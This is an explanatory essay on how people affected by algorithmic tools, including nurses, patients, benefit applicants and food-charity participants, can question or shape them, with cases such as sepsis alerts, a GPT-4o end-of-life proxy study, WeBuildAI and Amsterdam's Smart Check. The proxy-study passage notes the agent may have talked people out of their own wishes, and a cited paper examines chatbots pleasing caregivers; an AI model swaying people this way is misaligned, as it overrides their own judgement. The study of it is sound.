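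Sepsis can kill quickly, so a rule that makes staff start treatment at once protects patients when a nurse is inexperienced or a physician is busy. A hospital could keep that benefit and still allow for cases like this one, for example by letting a bedside nurse pause the fluids while a physician reviews a specific objection. The review would have to be fast, because a pause is dangerous for a patient who does need the fluids.

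A protocol can also take up staff's attention even when it doesn't require any treatment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente says that its care teams make the decisions and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the tools. Both accounts could be true, since a nurse may be free to decide what to do about an alert but still have to check it.

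### The BioButton and nurses' bargaining power

In 2023, UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton in a bone marrow transplant unit. The BioButton is a small sensor worn on the chest that continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. The hospital called it "transformational", but Melissa Beebe, a nurse there for 17 years, found its alerts vague. They reported a change in vital signs without specifics, and following them up often produced nothing useful.

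Beebe, who also represented the California Nurses Association, requested a formal discussion before the hospital introduced the devices, as the union's contract allowed. The nurses wanted to know how well the BioButton worked on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to an alert, but according to Beebe the managers had few clear answers. The managers said the device could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, a particular risk in that unit. Beebe objected that the early signs of such a stroke include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the device measured. By the time heart rate and breathing changed, the patient might be close to death.

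The hospital stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says nurses were noticing problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis Health says it tested the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided against adopting it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over those monitors. The two accounts are compatible, but only Beebe's compares the device with nurses.

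The contract gave nurses a formal right to question managers before the devices arrived, but managers could go ahead without good answers. It's hard to tell how much the discussion contributed to the hospital's later decision to drop the device, since the pilot's results alone might have been enough. A stronger clause could have required the hospital to agree with nurses in advance on what would count as success, and to remove the device if it fell short.

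Nurses in New York have raised concerns about AI publicly as well as with their employers. In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association rallied at City Hall and told a council committee that large private hospitals were spending money on AI while wards remained understaffed. Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, testified about Sofiya, an AI agent that calls patients before a heart procedure. The unit's head credits Sofiya with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Forbes said nurses still have to check its work, so if the figure excludes that time, the real saving is smaller.

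In mid-January 2026, 15,000 nurses at New York City hospital systems were on strike. Scientific American lists safer staffing levels and workplace protections as their demands, but not a say over AI. Staffing still affects how much nurses' knowledge counts, because a nurse with too many patients has less time to examine each one and find a reason to question an alert.

### When the professionals are wrong

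Hart's story strongly supports bedside judgement, but it is one case, told by the person who turned out to have a physician's support. A nurse who refused fluids and harmed a patient would be less likely to tell a magazine about it. Professionals can also be defending their own status when they say they are defending patients. Beebe was a union representative as well as an experienced nurse, and the physicians at Duke had an interest in believing they did not need reminders from nurses.

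Some of those physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that the tool would be more useful elsewhere, because emergency doctors at a large teaching hospital were already good at spotting sepsis. Duke's records suggest their care had serious gaps. In the six months to August 2018, before the launch, 1,377 patients developed sepsis in the emergency department, and only 50.9% of them received antibiotics and two recommended tests within three hours.

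The physicians may still have been right about detection. Clinicians on the project thought most failures came from not following up after staff had recognised sepsis, so much of the software tracks treatment. A physician could be good at diagnosing sepsis and still need a nurse to call about a missing dose. Hospital leaders could see this pattern in the statistics more easily than a doctor dealing with one emergency after another.

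Other evidence suggests that clinicians do better when they respond to a good alert. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a two-year study of a Johns Hopkins tool in five hospitals. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The researchers did not assign patients to quick or slow confirmation, so part of the difference could reflect clearer cases or less busy wards. The result also depends on a clinician reviewing and agreeing with the alert, so it doesn't support treating patients on the alert alone.

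Alerts vary in quality too. Many US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, and later evaluations found it much less accurate than its marketing had suggested. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that a newer version performs better. A hospital can only decide case by case whether to trust its staff or its software. It can use both for a while, as UC Davis did with the BioButton, and record which detects a problem first and how often each is wrong.

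Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, proposes a simpler rule, which is to ask nurses before doctors and, "if the doctor and nurse disagree, believe the nurse". Shah had first staffed a data science team with doctors and no nurses, until the chief nursing officer objected. The rule is a useful correction in hospitals that rarely ask nurses, but it would not have helped in Henderson, where the two people who disagreed were both nurses. Hart had examined the patient and could point to the catheter, while the charge nurse was relying on the alert.

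## Affected people with little formal say, and those who speak for them

A nurse can refuse an order, and a nurses' union can make managers answer questions about a new device. Patients, benefit applicants and arrested people usually have less formal say, for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a letter explaining the tool doesn't help a patient in a coma, and people can't dispute a score they don't know exists.

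### Five reasons for having little say

Several well-documented examples come from people who work on or around AI systems. For their study of people with loose ties to AI, Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 of these workers and gave them pseudonyms.

Some people don't know what a tool is for, or that it exists, and they need notice early enough to act on it. Katie labelled data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. She did not realise that her work could serve purposes she disagreed with until one task involved tagging photographs of border crossings. Knowing this was enough to help her, because she was free to turn such tasks down. Visa applicants to Canada can't get such notice from the federal register, which has no entry under the name of the Chinook tool.

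Other people know about the system but have no legal standing to object. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that companies trained language models on her online community's content, and she was unwilling to contribute to the training. Her only choices were to accept it or leave the community. She had no contract to enforce, and she said of companies asking for consent, "They don't have to." She needed a right to refuse this one use of the content, and more information would not have helped her.

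A person may also depend on whoever makes the decision. Fiona moderated content for a company whose recruiters had described the job as slightly challenging. It turned out to involve gruesome videos of the war in her home country, and she could not withdraw her consent to that part of the work. Falen, who labels therapy data for another company, can decline a distressing session and get a different one. People in a dependent position need a way to refuse without losing the job or benefit, and someone independent to complain to. Applicants in the Avola study had no independent person to complain to, because the city passed complaints back to the caseworker. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, point out that people may not feel free to decline an invitation to take part when it comes from an institution with power over their lives.

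A right can be useless to people who lack the time or money to exercise it. Katie reported that most workers on Mechanical Turk click past long consent documents because "time is money". Shorter documents would help, as would paying workers for the time they spend reading or having a representative read the terms for many workers.

Some people cannot decide at all. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), a man in Singapore describes his mother's last hours. She had said that she wanted a quiet death, but in the panic he told the doctor the wrong thing. By then she needed a representative who could stay calm and a record of her wishes that the doctor could find, since neither notice nor money would have helped her.

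### Three steps and three types of participant

Ajmani and colleagues arrange what people need as a ladder with three steps, each of which requires the ones below it. Being informed means having enough information and understanding to decide whether to take part. Consent means being able to agree or refuse without coercion. Agency means being able to shape both the result and one's own participation, which is broader than formal agency. The idea comes from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which ranks public consultations by how much power they give citizens.

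The study also describes three types of participant. Sabrina is a "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw if she could. Fiona, who set up a support group for other moderators, is an "unsupported activist", who gets little backing when she fights for others. The "well-intentioned practitioner" is a researcher or developer who tries to inform and consult people but can't do so on a large scale. Sean, who builds tools for farmers, consulted them at every major step. Maddie trains models on public datasets and cannot contact everyone whose writing is in them, so she writes articles for the public and finds the effort "hollow".

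Twelve interviews can show that these obstacles exist and how one leads to another, but not how common they are or how many data contributors would withdraw if they could. The researchers recruited through research chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderator forums, where people with strong views on AI are probably easy to find. They also used the ladder to interpret the interviews, so the interviews don't test it.

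None of the 12 took part as the subject of a bail, benefit or treatment decision. The ladder fits compulsory decisions badly, because a person can have formal agency without reaching the second step. An arrested person, for example, does not consent to a risk score, but a lawyer can still speak for them at a hearing and an appeal can free them.

### Who speaks for affected people

When people cannot take part, someone else may represent them. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who separated several ways to judge representatives: whether the people they represent accept them, whether they resemble those people, and whether they advance those people's interests. These criteria can conflict. Voters may widely accept an elected representative who has little in common with them, while a lottery produces representatives who resemble the group but whom nobody chose.

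The table covers five common kinds of representative. Their exact powers vary between countries.

| Representative | Who appoints it | What it can do | How it can misrepresent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian or health proxy | A court, the law (for parents) or the person in advance | Decide in the person's place, within legal limits | Puts its own wishes or fears first, or hardly knows the person |
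| Advocate, such as a defence lawyer | The person, a court or a support service | Advise, speak and challenge, but not decide | Has too little time for each client, or argues for what it thinks is best for them |
| Ombudsman | Usually a parliament or council | Investigate, mediate and recommend | Hears mainly from people who complain |
| Civil society group | Its own founders or members | Publish, campaign and sometimes sue | Follows its donors or its cause, and the people it speaks for can't dismiss it |
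| Advisory council | Usually the deployer or a public authority | Give advice | Has members chosen for being agreeable, or lends approval to a decision already made |

Guardians and proxies can have less legal authority than their titles suggest, even though they seem the most powerful of these representatives. People in Singapore can appoint a legally recognised proxy to act for them once they lose capacity. But according to Sim and colleagues, doctors there don't have to follow the proxy's instructions about resuscitation and must instead consider the patient's best interests.

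Advisory councils have the weakest powers, and their value depends on what officials do with the advice. A council that has met for years without changing a decision is probably not representing anyone effectively. Some councils are standing bodies, such as Amsterdam's Participation Council, and others meet once. In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin describes two citizens' juries that a British health research institute held in 2019 on how to trade accuracy against explainability in AI. Lin asks who chooses the questions for such bodies, and whether governments and companies will follow the answers only when convenient. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that this is already a pattern in the United States, where participatory processes now document what communities say very well but do not limit what institutions do. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest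 recording participants' views so that others can check whether they had any effect.

Serving on a committee can even harm the person who joins it. Wielinga and Buijsman, following the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, warn that members may help a tool's owner introduce it smoothly more than they help their own group. The committee's standards of evidence may also exclude what members came to say. In one of Pohlhaus's examples, people of colour who are asked to speak about everyday slights must then prove that each one was not a misunderstanding.

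### Patients who can no longer decide

Most representatives can ask the people they represent what they want, but a patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't answer, even when the decision is whether to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the heart stops. In many countries the representative must then use "substituted judgment", which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides into the question of what the patient would have chosen in this situation if able to decide, and the moral claim that the representative should make the same choice. A young child has never been able to judge independently, so a parent has to rely much more on the child's best interests.

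Representatives often misjudge what a patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives. *PreCare* (2025) cites research in which patients and their spouses disagreed about life-sustaining treatment in up to 46.6% of cases. Written instructions only partly solve this problem. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* reports that most people never write any, and that those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises.

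Sim and colleagues explored whether an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o could act as a proxy. They recruited 15 people aged 40 or over, six of whom could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy. Each person told the agent what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness when relatives disagreed. For each, they chose for or against CPR, saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their answers shaped the agent's recommendation in the next round.

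The participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. This figure overstates how well it predicted their wishes, because they gave their verdict after reading its reasons. In nine of the 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person changed their mind. The agent matched the original choice in 56 cases, about 75%. A much simpler method, predicting that everyone would give the group's most common answer to each scenario, would have matched 53, although it uses answers the agent had not seen.

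The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret. The agent's reasons may have helped people understand their own values, and one participant said it gave them "words that describe what I'm feeling". But the agent may also have talked people out of what they wanted. With an incapacitated patient, nobody could tell which had happened.

A correct prediction can also miss the reason behind a choice. One mother in the study thought CPR was not very effective but chose it in most scenarios so that her children would know somebody had tried. Her answer might change if her children told her they would rather let her go in peace. A daughter who knew this could take it into account, but an agent that had recorded only a preference for CPR could not.

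The dispute over prediction predates these agents. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the best-known proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who suggested in 2014 that researchers survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. A newer version, the personalised patient preference predictor, would adapt a language model to the patient's own digital records. The main argument for it is that human representatives often misjudge what patients would want and, as *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* stresses, may find the responsibility very hard to bear.

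Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that the personalised version faces a dilemma. If the patient's records contain relevant evidence, people can read it directly and see its context. If they contain none, the model can still produce a plausible answer, but one based at best on what similar people tend to want. The second point is strong because a family under stress may not notice that the answer has little to do with the patient. The first is weaker because a patient may have left thousands of messages, and nobody at the bedside has time to read them all. Software could find the relevant ones and show them to the family verbatim, without making a prediction.

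Predictions from group data can also be unfair. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which tells staff not to attempt CPR. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences. A model trained on such records could recommend CPR for a Black patient who didn't want it, partly because other patients mistrusted hospitals.

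Even if the model were accurate, it would still be unclear who has the authority to act on its answer. Sim and colleagues' participants were divided: one would have trusted the agent over relatives who "want you to live no matter what", while another said the decision was too painful for a bot to make. The researchers favour giving the agent a limited role as an advocate that repeats and explains the person's wishes, alongside human oversight. Their results best support using the agent earlier, while the person is well enough to correct it.

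Caregivers may also ask a general-purpose chatbot for advice, in which case the person typing is not the patient. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) examines such conversations and records separately whether the AI mentions the patient's wishes and whether it asks about them. The distinction is useful because a phrase like "if she wishes to continue" mentions a preference without prompting anyone to find out what it is.

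### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

Most of these arrangements assume that affected people should have more influence over AI, either directly or through others. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) disputes the most ambitious form of that idea, the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation lacks a good justification, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt it.

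*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains the first objection. Democratic procedures are expensive and slow, so they need a justification such as coercive power or pervasive effects on people's lives. Himmelreich argues that AI adds neither. A court can jail people with or without a risk score, and it should already answer to the public for how it uses that power, so a separate democratic process for its software would be redundant.

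One objection to participation is that it demands resources that the people it is meant to help often lack. Wielinga and Buijsman quote Himmelreich's observation that the most marginalised "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to organise effectively. If they stay away, others will shape the result, and if they take part, they take on a burden that better-off people can more easily bear. Kayla, an activist in Ajmani and colleagues' study, had a similar worry about teaching the public to understand AI. She said nobody has to be an expert on kitchen appliances, because regulators and companies are responsible for making them safe. Himmelreich would rather make existing administrative and executive decision-making bodies more democratic.

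Critics reply that existing institutions often leave the important choices undecided. Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law requiring AI systems to watermark their output, and point out that passing it would not mean voters had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI. They also cite a study finding that civil servants in Dutch municipalities, rather than politicians, often decided to develop algorithms. Lin adds that elected governments can respond more to industry and the wealthy than to everyone else.

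The argument about coercion is less one-sided. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, since nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. But nobody can opt out of electricity either, and being unable to avoid AI in general doesn't show that a benefit applicant should have a say in one particular tool. Wielinga and Buijsman argue more convincingly that government systems for detecting fraud or predicting crime are coercive by Himmelreich's own standard. Himmelreich could respond that the coercion comes from the agency, not its software. But software that changes whom an agency investigates also changes how the agency uses its power, so someone still has to approve that change.

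The two sides are closer on the burden to participants than the titles of their papers suggest. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that involving everyone is neither feasible nor desirable, and want representative groups with the power to refuse a system. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants and mainly ask them whether and how to use a tool, which takes less work than helping to design it. They accept that some benefit recipients are too ill to take part, and that asking people to participate is unfair if their views can't have any effect. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, proposes that cities scale participation to the risk and compare the cost of participation with the cost of harmful systems.

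*The urban right to AI* also addresses the worry that residents lack expertise. It proposes that residents decide on objectives and acceptable risks, and that experts contribute within those limits. In practice, it is hard to separate residents' decisions from experts' decisions. For example, the score at which a county recommends stricter release conditions is a technical setting, but choosing it also involves judging how much risk the public should accept.

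Some supporters of participation concede part of Himmelreich's case. *Power to the People?* (2022) accepts that some decisions are better left to democratic institutions and laws, and that company-run consultations can't replace democratic politics. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but identify eight sceptical arguments they consider misconceptions.

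Avola's city gives some support to both sides. Its aldermen had the authority to reject the tool, but nobody tracked its error rate, so a democratic institution lacked the information it needed. Better administration of the kind Himmelreich wants could fix that, because staff can count wrong refusals without inviting applicants to meetings. But they are much less likely to learn from their files why a wrongly refused applicant never complained.

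## Taking part in the design of a tool

If a city consulted applicants while it was still designing a screening tool, they could tell it how the screening goes wrong before any refusal letters went out. But being consulted does not give applicants power, because someone else usually chooses whom to ask, which decisions are still open and what to do with the answers.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs. The two lowest are forms of non-participation, the next three are tokenism, and the top three give citizens real power. Arnstein was writing about American programmes to improve poor neighbourhoods, where officials often invited residents to meetings but kept the decisions for themselves. The examples in the table are invented and concern a city that plans to use a tool to screen benefit applications.

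| Rung | What citizens get | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | They run the programme | A claimants' organisation commissions the tool and can cancel it |
| 7. Delegated power | They have the deciding voice on some matters | Claimants hold most of the seats on the board that approves the tool |
| 6. Partnership | They negotiate and share decisions with officials | The city and a claimants' union must agree on the tool's inputs |
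| 5. Placation | A few of them may advise, but officials decide | An advisory council recommends changes |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for their opinions and promise nothing | The city sends claimants a survey |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell them what will happen | The city posts a leaflet |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat their objections as something to cure | A workshop helps claimants to worry less about the tool |
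| 1. Manipulation | Officials use them as evidence of public support | Claimants sit on a committee that exists only to endorse the tool |

The ladder measures power over a decision, but the decision may be trivial. Claimants with a veto over the wording of the login page would rank high on the ladder but have no influence over whom the city investigates. The ladder also doesn't show whether the people taking part are the ones the tool will affect.

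*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) separates four questions about a project: why it involves people, what is open to change, who takes part and in what form. Each answer falls on a scale of four modes. An organisation consults people when it collects their preferences, for instance by having them rank options. It includes them when they discuss options it has already defined, and collaborates with them when they help to create the options. People own a project when they shape the procedure as well as decide the outcome. A project can therefore score high on one question and low on another. Delgado and colleagues don't assume that every project should aim for ownership.

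They applied this framework to 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods.

| Question | What the 80 projects did |
|---|---|
| Why involve people? | All wanted to improve the user's experience, and 52 wanted to fit the tool to people's preferences and values. Only 8 wanted participants to help shape its scope and purpose. |
| What is open to change? | All let participants influence the user interface. Only 8 let them influence the model, for example its inputs or the score that triggers a decision. None let them rule out AI. |
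| Who takes part? | In 74 projects the leaders chose the participants. Three projects involved community members from beginning to end. |
| What form does it take? | 68 projects collected preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and 57 of these did so only once. |

The way the researchers chose papers partly explains why they found that nobody could rule out AI. They looked for papers that described the design of an AI system, so a project whose participants had talked the designers out of using AI would probably not have qualified. But this doesn't explain why nine in ten designers didn't open the model's inputs and thresholds to participants, which they could have done without giving up the project.

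Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had written such papers, most of whom seem to have wanted to do more. They described short deadlines, little money and managers with other priorities. One said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," but still thought this was better than nothing. Many projects saved time by using stand-ins, with teachers playing children in one and actors playing patients in another. Some teams also put user research specialists between the model's builders and the participants, and one technical interviewee "hardly got to talk to them at all".

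### Finding the participants

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), a more recent review, examines how AI projects find participants, drawing on 37 projects and interviews with five researchers. Some of the projects come from Delgado and colleagues' collection, so the two reviews overlap. The projects' researchers usually started the recruitment, mostly by approaching organisations such as charities and advocacy groups. They recruited people who would use the tool or who produced data for it more often than people who would only be subject to its decisions. Some papers did not record clearly who had recruited whom.

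All five interviewees had relied heavily on personal contacts. Approaching strangers had mixed results. One interviewee's colleague had emailed dozens of local non-profits but started no collaborations. Another interviewee still sent such messages, because a researcher who stays "too close to home" keeps hearing from people with the same interests. Some communities also had good reasons not to reply. The same interviewee said that academics work "in the wake of" whatever their university has already done to a community.

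Three of the five researchers said that the organisations they had worked with no longer used the tools they had built together. Some researchers had moved to another university, and some organisations had changed how they collected data, which made the tool useless. People can therefore spend months shaping a tool that hardly affects anyone. The work may still help in other ways, since partner organisations had gained funding, better record-keeping or more credibility with governments. But these accounts come only from the researchers. Kim and colleagues did not interview the organisations, some of which might have preferred a tool that lasted.

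### Turning preferences into votes

Asking people only once is especially limiting when a tool makes thousands of recommendations, because nobody can attend a meeting about each one. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this by modelling each participant's preferences and using the models to vote.

They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose a charity for each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, one dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the food. The organisation wanted a tool that would reduce the work and spread donations more fairly, but it was unsure how much further volunteers should drive to reach people in greater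 need.

Over a year, 23 participants helped to settle this: three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one a couple who took part together) and six donors. Each began by choosing between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times. The pairs differed in up to eight factors, including travel time, the area's poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. From these choices, a program estimated how much each factor mattered to the person. A recipient's score is μ(x) = β·x, where x lists the recipient's characteristics and β lists the person's weights for them. Someone who keeps choosing the poorer area, even when it is further away, gets a large weight for poverty and a small one for travel time.

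Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten preferred the model that the program had learned and five preferred their own rule. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched their owners' answers between 56% and 94% of the time. The volunteer whose model matched 56% of the time had written a rule that matched 80% of the time.

The way the researchers asked also affected what people appeared to want. One staff member put poverty and income first when she wrote rules, but when she chose between pairs, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She decided that the model based on her choices between pairs was more realistic, but someone else might have called the rule-based model her considered view. Preferences can also change as people learn more. A researcher who had used similar models to allocate resources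 told Delgado and colleagues that it was like "trying to hit a moving target".

When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With m recipients, the one in position k gets m − k points, so three recipients would get 2, 1 and 0. The software adds up the points and shows the twelve highest-scoring recipients, with reasons, to a dispatcher, who makes the decision.

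### What the weights decide

Most participants wanted some groups to count more than others. On average, they gave the staff 46% of the votes, the recipient organisations 24%, the volunteers 19% and the donors 11%. Suppose the groups must choose between three charities, A, B and C, and everyone within a group agrees. The rankings below are invented, but the weights are the participants' averages.

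| Group | Weight | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.46 | A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipient organisations | 0.24 | B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Volunteers | 0.19 | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Donors | 0.11 | B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total with these weights** | | | **1.22** | **1.08** | **0.70** |
| **Total with equal weights (0.25 each)** | | | **1.00** | **1.50** | **0.50** |

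A's weighted total is 0.46 × 2 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.19 × 1 + 0.11 × 1 = 1.22, so A gets the food. Three of the four groups put B first, and B would win easily if the weights were equal. If the other groups keep their relative shares, A wins whenever the staff have more than about 42% of the votes. Whoever sets the weights can decide the result without changing anyone's preferences.

The list of options also affects the result. If charity C drops out because it is closed that day, A gets 0.46 and B gets 0.54, so B wins even though the weights and opinions haven't changed. C had no chance of getting the food, but the staff ranked it between A and B, which gave A a two-point lead over B in their ranking. Whoever decides which charities are eligible therefore has some power over the result, perhaps without knowing it.

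At 412 Food Rescue, the participants themselves chose how much weight each group's votes would carry. Thirteen of 15 gave the staff the most, because the staff ran the operation and knew all of it. Nearly everyone gave donors the least or tied them for last, and the donors agreed. Each group's votes were split equally among its members, and there were only three staff, so one staff member's model had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with three for a recipient organisation's model.

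The people who ate the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually didn't know how the food reached them and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Charity workers were supposed to speak for them as part of the recipients' 24% of the votes. The researchers planned to include clients later. Clients might have ranked charities differently or disagreed that the staff deserved almost half the votes.

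Other projects have let participants decide how much weight to give different kinds of votes. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), 38 residents divided 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 of 121 proposals. The calculation combined their individual votes with support for shared aims, and the residents chose how much weight each would have before it ran. They could then see how much of a proposal's support had come from each.

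Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, propose a more general method. A model for each party scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1, and another model predicts how likely each outcome is. If a bank scores repayment at 1 and default at 0, and repayment has an 80% chance, the bank's expected score for lending is 0.8. A compromise rule then combines the parties' expected scores to choose an action. The software compares several such rules and picks the one that does best on measures its user selects, which gives that user much the same power as the person who sets the weights in the food example. The method also accepts synthetic preferences in place of real ones, so an organisation could call its tool participatory even if none of the parties had taken part.

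### Did the votes improve the result?

Lee and colleagues tested the finished tool on 1,760 past donations. Its choices spread the food much more evenly than the dispatchers' had. The half of recipients that had received the least got about 20% of donations, compared with 5% before. The food also went to poorer areas, and the median journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

These are good results, but they don't show that participation produced them. The dispatchers' choices were uneven partly because they relied on habit and memory and tended to pick charities they had used recently, a problem that software avoids whoever designs it. Random choice spread the donations more evenly than the tool did, though it did not favour poorer areas. To measure the effect of participation, the researchers would have needed to compare their tool with one that the staff or the engineers had designed alone.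 The test also used old records, so no volunteer could refuse a trip and no charity could turn food away.

The clearest benefit may have been what the staff learned. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied a lot. One staff member suspected that the organisation had mainly been hearing from volunteers who complained. The staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized charities. An organisation could learn such things from the models even if it never used them to vote.

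With *WeBuildAI*, people can still only rank the options in front of them. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on software that assigns pupils to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences may even hold back social justice. A parent can rank five schools but can't use the ranking to ask for a better school nearby. Similarly, people could use the food models to send a donation to a poorer area, but not to express the view that families there needed money more than surplus bread. To express that view, people need a way to object to the whole project.

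### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A council of citizens in Amsterdam made that kind of objection to Smart Check, a tool for screening welfare applications that the city began designing in 2019. Until then, caseworkers decided which applications looked suspicious and sent them to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the tool would lead to fewer investigations and find more real errors, saving €2.4 million a year.

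Amsterdam officials had reason to be careful because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm, and had resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, the city hired consultants, tested for bias and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

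The city also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups that advised it on work and welfare. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, calls the council's input valuable. Staff presented the plan in late 2021, answered questions and held two more meetings. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, recalled, "We distrusted it from the start."

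In March 2022 the council advised the city that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Its members considered it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of possible fraud. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Finally, they objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

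The city continued with the tool after cutting the number of variables and removing some that could lead to discrimination, including age. The version it later tested used 15 variables, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender or nationality. Openresearch.amsterdam adds that the team took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly.

### How the bias changed direction

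Leaving out nationality did not prevent bias, because other variables can be related to it. In May 2022 the city looked at how the first model treated past applications. Lighthouse Reports, one of the three news organisations, gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in its technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
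|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had been flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it still flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city judged fairness by the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. By the third row, it was harder on Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often mistaken. When groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, correcting one of these gaps can widen another. City officials were therefore making a political decision as well as a technical one when they chose the measure.

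The team then changed the weights of past applications in the training data. Among those that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. It did the reverse for the other applications. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion that the model could learn from past investigations. The reweighting worked on the old applications, but in the live pilot of 2023 bias appeared in the opposite direction.

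| Stage | Whom the process wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the tool | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants (30% more likely), people with non-Western nationalities (almost twice as likely) and men (14% more likely) |
| Corrected model, on past applications | Almost no difference by nationality, but still men |
| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Women (22% more likely than men) and Dutch nationals |

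Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not tested for. The correction for nationality appears to have made that bias worse.

### Two accounts of the pilot

The city and the journalists disagree about how well the tool worked, and the dates differ too.

| Question | The city's accounts | The journalists' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| When was the pilot? | April to August 2023 on the research platform; April to July in the algorithm register | June to August 2023 |
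| Did it reduce needless investigations? | Yes, there were fewer wrong flags | No, it flagged more people than before |
| Did it find errors better than caseworkers? | It appeared to perform better | Hardly any difference |
| Was it biased? | The analysis was inconclusive | Yes, against women and Dutch nationals |
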